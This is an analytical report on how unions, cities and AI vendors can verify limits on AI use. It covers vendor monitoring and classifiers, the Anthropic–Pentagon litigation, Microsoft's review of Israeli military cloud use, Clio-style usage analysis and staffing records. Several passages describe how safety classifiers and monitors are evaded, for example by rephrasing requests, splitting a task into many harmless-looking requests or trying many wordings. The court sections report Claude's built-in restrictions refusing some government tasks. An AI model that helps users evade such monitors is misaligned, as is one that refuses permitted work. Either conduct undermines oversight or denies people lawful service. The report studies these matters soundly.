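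The taps are supposed to keep the results of secret computing from leaving the data centre, but they do not stop the computing itself. This approach makes sense for a stolen or forbidden model, but a list of one agent's mistakes can do harm without leaving the employer's building. If the employer ran the scoring program on an office computer, a supervisor could read the list on the screen.

A tap on the office's internet connection would be more useful when the AI runs in the cloud, because transcripts sent from office computers to any AI service would have to pass through it. It would not capture traffic from a phone with its own connection. The employer would also have to store all of the office's traffic and the keys to decrypt it. The stored traffic would contain copies of transcripts, which conflicts with the agreement's 30-day limit on keeping them. If the employer deleted those copies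 on time, the union would have only 30 days to challenge a hash.

### What a union or a city could use

States could in principle require these systems in a treaty and pay for them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, most of which include on-site inspectors, and its own plan relies on moving the chips into monitored facilities. A union that represents 400 call-centre agents cannot ask for measures like these.

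The union could ask the employer to choose a vendor that offers attestation when the contract next comes up for renewal. Until then, the vendor could send each new version's hash and release notes directly to the accountant. Without attestation, the hash does not prove that the version is running. But to hide a scoring module, the vendor would have to lie to a third party, and it has little reason to take that risk for one customer. Reviewing the source code is probably too expensive for one local union, but several unions whose employers use the same product could share an expert.

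The union can also adopt the human layers of the scheme by Baker and colleagues without any new technology. Someone has to buy and install a secret scoring tool, and supervisors have to use it. The agreement could protect anyone in these roles who reports the tool.

A city is in a better position because it is the vendor's customer. One expert review of Flock's software could also serve the thousands of agencies that use it. If the attestation covered the sharing settings, Mountain View could have learned about the "statewide lookup" on the first day. The city could also ask for a log like CORDE's, in which the software must record each message and its recipient before sending it. In Mountain View, this log would have shown whether federal agencies got any plate information from their own searches. It could not have revealed an officer who ran a search and then phoned a federal agent with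 the result.

AI vendors that sell to the military may get the least from these methods, because the Pentagon decides whether an attestation can leave its closed network. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

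## What AI vendors can see of their customers' use

A vendor that runs a model on its own servers knows which version is running without an attestation. The type of deployment and the contract determine what the vendor can see of its customers' use.

### From the vendor's servers to the customer's laptop

If the call centre's assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives each request as text. It can store the text, charge for it and run it through *classifiers*, smaller models that score requests for signs of forbidden use. The contract may limit what the vendor can do with the text. Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the vendor deletes the text once it has answered. A classifier can still score each request as it passes through, but the vendor's staff cannot read a suspicious one later.

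Many customers instead rent a model through a large cloud company and use it in a *tenancy*, their own walled-off area of that company's data centres. The customer then has two vendors, the cloud company and the model's developer. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models, developers cannot see customers' prompts or the model's answers. A developer usually learns how much customers use its model, because its income depends on it. The cloud company knows more about the volume of use but has normally promised not to look at the content.

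For an isolated network, the vendor supplies a copy of the model, and the customer or a contractor installs it. A classifier can run alongside the model, but its flags stay on the network. If the model runs on a device such as a laptop or drone, the vendor may know only how many copies it sold.

| Where the model runs | Content | Classifier flags | Volume and billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own servers | Reaches the vendor, though it may have to delete it | Reach the vendor | Complete |
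| Tenancy in another company's cloud | Usually hidden from the developer | Go to the cloud company, if to anyone | Detailed for the cloud company, totals for the developer |
| Isolated network | Stays inside | Stay inside | Whatever the customer reports |
| Device | Stays on the device | Usually none | Number of copies or licences |

A vendor can restrict how a model is used even when it can't monitor that use. A model trained to refuse a task will tend to refuse it on an isolated network too, but the vendor won't find out whether anyone asked, or whether someone rephrased the request and got an answer.

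### OpenAI's cloud-only deployment

OpenAI chose an arrangement near the top of the table for its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Its models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI runs and updates what it calls a "safety stack", which includes classifiers. OpenAI says it will not supply models with the guardrails off. Its security-cleared engineers work alongside government staff, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this architecture lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines, which concern mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it.

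If OpenAI's system works as described, the company can check far more than a vendor that hands over a copy of its model. It can also update its classifiers when users find ways around them. A filter installed once on an isolated network would gradually become useless against users who kept experimenting.

But OpenAI has published few of the details an outsider would need to judge the checking. It doesn't give the classifiers' error rates or say how long anyone keeps the requests. "In the loop" could mean that a researcher reads every flagged request or only attends a monthly meeting. The models run in classified environments, so the flags are presumably classified too, and the researchers who read them could not describe a breach to the public or to most of their colleagues. Those researchers also depend on the government for the clearances they need for this work.

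The classifiers also have a harder task than those with the best published results. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous information, mainly about weapons. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Instructions for making a nerve agent look much the same whoever asks for them, but a request to find phones that spent the night at the same address may be part of a lawful foreign investigation or of a search through Americans' private lives, and the text may not show which. An analyst can also have software divide the job into 50 requests that each look harmless. Even a correct flag would not show that the surveillance was intentional, which OpenAI's clause requires for a breach.

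Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Anthropic had just lost the same customer, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI said that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The evidence in Anthropic's lawsuits largely supports this criticism as it applies to Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon.

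### Anthropic's two limits on a network it could not see

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February 2026, Amodei (2026) refused to drop two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that current AI is too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with purchased data about Americans.

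Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the Pentagon complied with either limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the arrangement in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Once Anthropic had supplied a model, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it had to train a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before approving. The court found that the two limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means.

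The ordinary commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic, which negotiated the limits, cannot see these scores, though they might have helped it check compliance.

Anthropic said in an April 2026 court filing that it had no visibility into its deployed models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*. This was a good defence against the charge that the company might sabotage a military operation, but it was also an admission that Anthropic would have to rely on the Pentagon's own word about whether it kept its promises.

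### The question to a contractor

A vendor that can't see how a customer uses its model can still ask about it. Sometime before the end of February, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press accounts that Anthropic put in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

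Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, treated the question as a threat. He wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. In a memo of 2 March, he listed the question among the reasons for seeing the company as a risk, and said the existing contract clearly permitted the use at issue. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

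Outsiders cannot determine what the executive meant. The district court noted that the record did not show whether the concern was about Claude's ability to do the task, law or morality, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation. Before the Pentagon took action against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to the use.

Michael read an offer by Anthropic in much the same way. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have thought of this as flexibility, but Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He had reason to object, because it sounds unworkable for a commander to have to phone a company in the middle of an operation. But a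 question asked afterward doesn't delay any operation, and it is about the mildest form of checking available to a vendor with no logs.

### Two statutes and two rulings

On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The first statute, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the company did not meet this definition, that the designation was arbitrary, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into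 Claude. It conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a lack of trust. Lin also cited an email about the draft contract, in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" on 4 March, the day after the designation.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The ruling didn't oblige it to buy Claude or accept the limits. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

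The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its function. Appeals under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He described the episode with the contractor as a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in the operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic's good intentions did not matter under this reading of the statute.

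According to Bot Mutiny, the majority also answered the point about the missing kill switch, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a fair point about future models, but the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would not be enough. Testing cannot remove the worry entirely, however, because a trained refusal might appear only in a situation that no tester thought of.

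Lin and the majority also disagreed about the government's motive. In the majority's timeline, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without suffering for it, and received a contract for up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the "all lawful uses" term, so the majority saw its action as part of a contract dispute, not as punishment for speech.

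In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", means something subversive and deceptive. She thought the statute did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes, and warned that the next vendor would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA, which had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

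On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

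### What Microsoft found in its own business records

Microsoft had more information in its dispute with Israel's defence ministry, because the ministry stored data in Microsoft's cloud. The limit was in Microsoft's standard terms, which the company says forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did with other cloud companies. On 6 August, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in the Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Microsoft's cloud. Their investigation, with +972 Magazine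 and Local Call, relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence. In July, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. It had disabled certain subscriptions of a unit in the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened the ministry's content. Those records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services.

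A vendor can therefore find evidence of a breach without reading customer files. But Microsoft could not have learned much from the storage figures alone, since 11,500 terabytes could just as well be drone footage or backups. The figures became useful once journalists reported what the storage held, where it was and which unit owned it. The Microsoft employees who had worked on the project presumably knew some of this too, and their emails were among the records. The May reviewers had asked about harm to people in Gaza, so their finding doesn't strictly contradict the one in September, but it does show how much a review's result depends on the question the reviewers ask.

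Disabling the subscriptions did not necessarily end the surveillance. The ministry kept other Microsoft services. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft had no way to check. Microsoft could check its other Israeli subscriptions for a sudden jump of several thousand terabytes, but the unit could have spread the data over many accounts.

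### Summaries that nobody can trace to a customer

AI companies have also looked for ways to learn from the content of conversations without having employees read them. Anthropic's system for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. It works roughly like this:

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones together.
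3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few users or conversations, and another model checks the rest for private information.
5. The system arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right topic 94% of the time. Anthropic has also used it to look for abuse, and found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. Clio also helped the company find mistakes in its classifiers, which had flagged job seekers' requests for CV help because they contained personal details.

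*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) followed Clio in analysing conversations without any researcher reading them. It used automated classifiers to sort about a million ChatGPT conversations by topic. The study covered consumer accounts but not business ones. Anthropic likewise excluded some organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio. A large customer that has negotiated confidentiality may therefore be missing from the analysis that could show how it uses AI.

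Even with full coverage, the call centre's union could easily miss a breach in such a report. Suppose the vendor sorts the month's 600,000 requests into 300 groups. The 600 forbidden requests would probably end up in a group called something like "summarising calls for staff training", because supervisors marked them "training". If the system puts 6% of requests in the wrong group, as in Clio's test, that is 36,000 requests, 60 times the number of forbidden ones. If a supervisor made only one forbidden request, the system would never show it separately, because it hides small groups to protect people.

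Some newer systems provably hide individual conversations. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) uses *differential privacy*, which adds a measured amount of randomness to the analysis. Its simplest form guarantees that adding one conversation to the data multiplies the chance of any particular result by at most e^ε, where *e* is about 2.72 and *ε* is a number the designers choose. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy.

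This guarantee also limits what a checker can find. Suppose *ε* is 1, and the union treats a certain pattern in the report as an alarm. If the alarm goes off in 1% of months with no forbidden conversations, it can go off in at most 2.7% of months with one, an increase by a factor of e. With 20 forbidden conversations, the maximum factor is e^20, or almost 500 million, so the guarantee no longer prevents detection. These reports, like a random sample of the log, can therefore reveal repeated forbidden use but will rarely reveal a single forbidden request.

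The union would do better to ask the vendor for a specific count. The supervisor in the earlier example had the assistant read 50 transcripts from a single agent. If the vendor reported each month how many requests had used more than 20 transcripts from one agent, the union would learn of such requests without seeing any transcripts. A supervisor who knew the threshold could still avoid being counted by asking for 20 at a time. The vendor's customer is the employer, so the employer would also have to authorise the report, and the union could make that authorisation part of the agreement.

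### The customer's secrets and the vendor's limits

Military customers have strong reasons to keep vendors out. Their prompts may contain targets, sources or the position of troops, and every additional reader could leak them. They also worry about losing a tool during an operation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Another objection, which Hegseth put in terms of a "veto power", is that voters did not elect AI companies to decide how the armed forces operate.

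The vendor can reply that nobody else might be checking. Courts rarely see classified work, and the government itself interprets many of the laws meant to limit surveillance. A vendor also knows more than its customer about how its model fails. If the customer signs a limit but forbids every way of checking it, the vendor can only trust the customer to comply, and by March 2026 neither side trusted the other.

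The arguments about operations apply mainly to a vendor that can block or change a model, and are much weaker against one that can only read a record afterwards. Secrecy is a good reason to deny access to the vendor's ordinary staff, but a weaker reason to deny it to people who already have clearances and work inside the customer's network. The Pentagon and a vendor could therefore agree on a monitor that cannot intervene, like the one in Claude Gov, and let cleared reviewers read the prompts it scored highest a few months later. The reviewers might tell the vendor only how many breaches they found. The review would come too late to prevent a breach, but the vendor would at least know whether to renew the contract.

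It is unclear whether the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such arrangements safer for vendors. Under the majority's reasoning, the deciding factor is the ability to manipulate a product, whatever the motive. OpenAI, which can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using its models, seems to have more of that ability than Anthropic did. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement anyway, probably because OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic had not. A right to read records would not have saved Anthropic's contract, since the Pentagon objected to the limits themselves.

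## Checking a promise not to replace named roles

The call centre's second promise is not to replace its billing-dispute specialists with AI. A union could not tell from the AI system's log whether the employer had kept this promise, even if it could read every entry. The log may show that the assistant closed 2,300 disputes last month, but it doesn't show how many specialists the centre employs, let alone how many it would have employed without the assistant. Even when both sides agree on how staffing has changed, they can disagree about the cause.

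### How a role can shrink

An employer can replace people in a role without dismissing anyone. Each way of doing so shows up in a different record:

| What happens | Record that shows it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | Termination letters, severance payments, notices to the state | A buyout that people accept "voluntarily" |
| Unfilled vacancy | Monthly list of posts, leaving dates, job adverts | Deleting the post when its holder leaves |
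| Reassignment | History of each person's title and team | A total headcount that stays the same |
| Outsourcing | Contractors' invoices, call-routing records | A contractor with its own AI, which the employer's log doesn't cover |
| Loss of hours | Payroll hours, rosters | A headcount that treats part-timers as full-time |
| Removal of tasks | Case records of who did each piece of work | Unchanged titles, hours and pay |

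Layoffs leave the clearest record, but a union that watches only for layoffs will miss a role that shrinks because departing staff aren't replaced. Some contracts don't cover that kind of loss either. ABC News agreed in early 2025 not to lay off current employees due to the use of generative AI, as Columbia Journalism Review reports. That protects a journalist who already works there, but the network could leave the job unfilled when they retire. The Eastern Illinois University memorandum in AFT's toolkit goes a little further. Besides layoffs, it bars the university from reducing a post's "appointment level" as a direct result of generative AI, which presumably covers a cut from full-time to half-time.

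Experts cited in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) think the biggest change may be to the tasks people do, rather than mass unemployment. That change would be the hardest to see in staffing records, because a specialist who used to settle disputes and now mostly checks the assistant's letters still has the same title, hours and pay.

### The call centre a year later

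Before the assistant could settle disputes, the call centre's 60 specialists closed 12,000 a month, or 200 each. A year later, 51 specialists close 10,200, which is still 200 each, and the assistant closes another 2,300. At that rate, the assistant does the work of 11.5 specialists. The employer laid nobody off but did not replace the nine specialists who left.

The monthly total has risen to 12,500, which would have taken 62.5 specialists at the old pace. The assistant therefore does the work of the nine empty posts and another 2.5 that the centre would have needed to keep up with growth. A list of leavers won't include those 2.5 posts because nobody held them.

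The figure of 11.5 is right only if the disputes the assistant closes are as hard as the others, and it probably gets the easy ones. If those would take a specialist half the average time, the assistant does the work of only 5.75 specialists. The remaining disputes are then harder on average, but the 51 specialists still close 200 each, so (if the overall mix hasn't changed) they must be working about 11% faster than before. The centre still manages with 11.5 fewer people than it would once have needed, but half of that saving comes from the specialists working faster. The assistant may be helping them, or they may be under more pressure or giving worse answers.

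The union should also look for disputes that the assistant closed and customers reopened. If specialists had to close a tenth of the assistant's 2,300 disputes again, the total includes those 230 twice, and the assistant settled only 2,070.

Whether any of this is a breach depends on the wording of the limit:

| Limit | Breach? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No layoffs because of AI | No | Termination records |
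| At least 60 specialists | Yes, by nine posts | Payroll |
| Fill each vacancy within 90 days | Yes, for each post empty longer than that | Leaving dates, adverts, job offers |
| Do not assign the specialists' tasks to AI | Yes, 2,300 times a month | Case records |

The staffing floor is the easiest to check, but its exception for falling demand could let the employer go below the floor even when demand has risen. Suppose the exception applies below 12,000 disputes a month. If the employer counts only the disputes that reach a specialist, it will report 10,200, a drop of 15%. The minimum then also drops by 15%, from 60 specialists to 51, which is how many the centre has. If the count includes the disputes the assistant closes, demand has gone up and the minimum is still 60.

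Under a duty to fill vacancies, every departure has to count as a vacancy. Otherwise the employer can abolish each post on the day its holder leaves. The employer could also advertise the job at a wage that nobody will accept, so the union would want to know the pay offered and how many applicants the centre turned down. The duty would not cover the 2.5 posts that never existed.

The ban on assigning tasks is the broadest, since the employer would have broken it even if all 60 specialists had kept their jobs. It also restricts the employer the most, and it would deny specialists help with tedious cases that some of them would gladly hand over. Timestamps can help identify specialists who only approve the assistant's answers, such as someone who opens and closes 40 disputes in ten minutes.

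### Estimating what would have happened without the AI

If the limit forbids replacement "with AI" but sets no number, the union has to show that the employer would have filled the posts if it had not had the assistant. Nobody can observe that, so the union has to estimate it.

The best starting point is a comparison with a similar site that doesn't use the assistant. Suppose the number of specialists fell by 15% at the first centre but by only 5%, from 40 to 38, at the employer's second centre, which has no assistant. If both would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, the difference of 10 percentage points, or six of the nine posts, is due to the assistant. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It removes the effect of anything that affected both centres equally, such as a bad year for the company.

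But the numbers are so small that one more resignation at the second centre would cut the estimate from six posts to 4.5. The employer may also have introduced the assistant at the first centre because it already had trouble recruiting there, in which case the two centres would have diverged anyway. And if the second centre took over some of the first one's disputes, it is no longer a valid comparison.

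The union can also compare the year with earlier ones. Nine departures among 60 people may be normal turnover, so the union should compare how often the employer filled the vacant posts. Suppose 27 specialists left over the previous three years and the employer replaced 25 of them. If it had kept filling posts at that rate, and each decision were independent, the chance of all nine posts staying empty would be less than one in ten billion. That would show only that the employer changed its hiring policy, not why. A single hiring freeze, possibly unrelated to AI, would explain all nine empty posts.

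Dates are easy to collect and hard to contest. If the employer advertised every vacancy until March, the assistant closed its first dispute in April, and no adverts have appeared since, the union has a decent case. But a new tool may arrive at the same time as a new annual budget, which can bring its own cuts. A hiring freeze that began before the assistant arrived doesn't clear the employer either, since a manager who knows the assistant is coming in April may well stop hiring in January.

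The most direct evidence is the business case, the document a manager writes to get money for the tool. The manager may state in it that the assistant will let the employer cut nine posts by December by not refilling them when people leave. But managers exaggerate savings to get approval, so the business case shows what the employer planned and not necessarily what happened. Managers who expect the union to read it will also word it carefully.

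Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice to employers from the layoff-tracking firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data company Lightcast that a plan must name the work AI changes. This is a good test for the union too. If the business case says the assistant will settle duplicate charges, and the specialists then stop getting those cases, that is much better evidence of replacement than a general remark about AI and efficiency.

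The employer will have other explanations, some of which can be checked against the same records. Falling demand is not the explanation here, because disputes rose by 4%. If the employer says it reorganised the work and gave some disputes to general agents, the case records should show those agents closing the disputes, but they show the assistant closing them.

A shortage of money is harder to rule out as the cause. The union could check whether the centre also left vacancies empty among its other 340 agents. If it filled those and froze only the specialists' posts, a shortage of money explains little. If it froze everything, the employer may have needed the savings, while the assistant made it possible to manage without these nine people. Both would then be causes, and whether that is enough to break the promise would depend on whether the limit is worded as "direct result" or "solely".

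### Asking employers to report it

New York asks employers whether automation contributed to layoffs. Its WARN Act requires them to notify the state before certain large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation." Employers who tick it must name the technology. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), more than 160 companies had filed notices by May 2026, and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reports no notices citing AI in the year since the change.

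If AI or automation had contributed to layoffs at even 3% of 160 companies, and all of them had answered honestly, the chance that no company ticked the box would be under 1%. So either such layoffs are very rare among the companies that file, or companies are not reporting them.

Employers seem much readier to mention AI elsewhere. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. This is a share of job cuts nationwide, not of companies in New York, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large. The public claims, however, may overstate AI's role. Human Resources Director reports that employers keep citing AI for layoffs and that labour data don't support them. An employer may impress investors by saying that AI lets it run with fewer people, but telling a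 state agency the same thing gains it nothing and may give a union grounds for a grievance.

The form also has faults. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call the checkbox mandatory. But National Law Review points out that the legislature never amended the law to match the form, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. They may also wonder what counts as automation, and whether the form is asking if it contributed to the layoffs or was the only reason for them. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, thinks that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

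Even an honest employer would not report the call centre's nine empty posts on this form, because New York requires notices for events such as a layoff of 250 or more full-time employees within 30 days, and the call centre laid nobody off. From July 2027, California will require employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the new law leaves the thresholds and penalties unchanged. Connecticut's rule, in effect since October, also relies on layoff notices.

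Some newer bills do cover vacancies. New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in 2026, and the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) says companies would report each year how many employees AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut and how many posts they had chosen not to refill because of it. The nine posts would count toward the last figure. But the state would publish an analysis by sector, region and business size, so the union could not look up its own employer.

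The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), introduced in the U.S. Senate by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, went to committee in November 2025. According to Workplace Privacy Report (2025), the bill would require quarterly figures, including posts that a company decided not to refill "substantially due to AI automation". House members introduced their own version in June 2026, and neither bill had become law by early December.

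These bills would close the gap for vacancies, but they still rely on employers to judge their own motives. Another New York bill, described by National Law Review, would be more useful to a checker. Before a "technological displacement", the employer would have to describe the tasks it plans to automate and name the AI supplier. The union could later compare that description with the case records. But the bill's definition of displacement includes the "elimination of employment positions", so the call centre's employer could say that the nine posts were vacant, not eliminated.

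### Notice and staffing in other agreements

Unions have often bargained for notice before the technology arrives. The Teamsters' 2023 agreement with the delivery company UPS is a good model because it defines technological change partly by its effect on staffing. *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*, a report by the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the definition, which covers a meaningful change in equipment that "diminishes the number of workers in any classification". UPS must tell the union well in advance, and a joint committee reviews the plan. If the change creates new work that replaces the members' work, members will do the new work. At the call centre, a similar clause would have required the employer to announce the assistant before any specialist left, and to give specialists any new work it created.

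The Hollywood agreements of 2023 dealt with AI more directly but covered the number of jobs in less detail. The screenwriters' contract required each studio to meet the union at least twice a year, at the union's request, to discuss the studio's use of generative AI. The studio could insist on confidentiality. These meetings can reveal that a studio is using a tool, but the clause did not require the studio to report how many writers it had hired.

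The actors' contract required notice and a chance to bargain if a producer used a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated character, in place of someone who "would have been engaged" in a human role. To enforce this, the union has to know whom the producer would otherwise have hired, which is the same problem the call centre's union has. The rule for digital replicas of actual performers is easier to check. If a producer makes a replica of an actor during a production and uses it in a scene the actor didn't perform, the actor gets paid for the days the scene would have taken in person. The replacement therefore shows up on the payroll, although the producer estimates the number of days.

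The dockworkers' contract for ports on the US East and Gulf coasts, which runs until 2030, bans fully automated equipment and allows semi-automated equipment only with an agreement about staffing. Dockworkers can see a new crane arrive and count its crew, but no one can check a software update this way.

The Center for American Progress reports that Las Vegas casino workers won severance pay in 2023 of $2,000 for each year of service if "technology or AI" eliminates their role. A worker with ten years' service would receive $20,000, which gives the worker a good reason to look for evidence that technology was the cause and the employer the same reason to deny it. Someone who resigns gets nothing, so this clause would not have paid any of the nine specialists.

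Employers often object that AI is changing too fast for contract language. Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, reports that a technical institute in British Columbia gave this reason for rejecting its faculty union's proposals. A film crew union in the province already has a contract that defines AI terms and requires employers to consult it before they deploy an AI tool. A union representative there says the language still holds up but needs a revamp. The objection has some force against a list of forbidden tools but very little against a staffing floor of 60, because the parties can still count staff as the technology changes.

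At the call centre, the agreement could require 60 days' notice before the assistant takes on any new kind of task. The notice would list the tasks, the posts the employer expects to no longer need, and the current number of specialists, their hours and the number of disputes they close. The employer would then update those figures every month, with separate counts for disputes closed by specialists, other agents, contractors and the assistant. The starting figures matter most, because if nobody recorded that 60 specialists were closing 12,000 disputes, the union could have a hard time proving it a year later.

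## Rights to information, experts and inspection

The employer would compile the monthly staffing figures itself, as it does the log. The union needs a right to inspect the underlying records to check either one.

### From notice to unannounced visits

Such rights range from a letter about a new tool to a visit that nobody expects. This is a rough order, by how much the employer has to open up:

| Step | What the union may do | What it could find at the call centre | What it could miss |
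|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hear about a tool before it starts | A plan to add "coaching insights" | Anything the employer leaves out |
| Documents | Read the vendor contract, settings and business case | A scoring feature the employer pays for | Whether anyone uses the feature |
| Logs | Read or sample the records of use | One request that read 50 of an agent's calls | Requests outside the log |
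| Live tests | Put requests to the working system | A list of errors in reply to a request for "coaching points" | Other tools |
| Interviews | Question agents and supervisors privately | A supervisor who pastes transcripts into a chatbot | Whatever people hide |
| Expert | Have a specialist examine code and databases | A stored table of agents' scores | Systems outside the expert's brief |
| Unannounced visit | Look at screens and installed software | A scoring program on a supervisor's computer | Phones, and other days |

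The later steps rely on the earlier ones. A visitor without a list of approved software may walk straight past a scoring program.

For a live test, the union's tester should use an ordinary supervisor's account, since a demonstration copy may have different settings. The employer could set up a fictional agent with 20 calls full of planted mistakes, so that the test doesn't expose a real person. If the tester asks for the mistakes in 30 different ways and the assistant refuses every time, the union can say with 95% confidence that the assistant would comply with fewer than about one in ten such requests. Even so, if the true rate were 9%, a supervisor who tried ten wordings would probably get a list of the agent's mistakes.

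Interviews cost little and can reveal things that no record contains. The interviewer might ask each of the 20 supervisors separately how they prepare a warning letter. If 19 describe the same form and one mentions "the dashboard", the union can ask about the dashboard next.

An employer given two weeks' notice of a visit has more than enough time to uninstall a program. Even an unannounced visit can fall on a day when the system isn't in use. If supervisors use a web-based tool one day in five and it leaves nothing on their computers, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four random visits will fall on a day they use it.

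### The American duty to supply information

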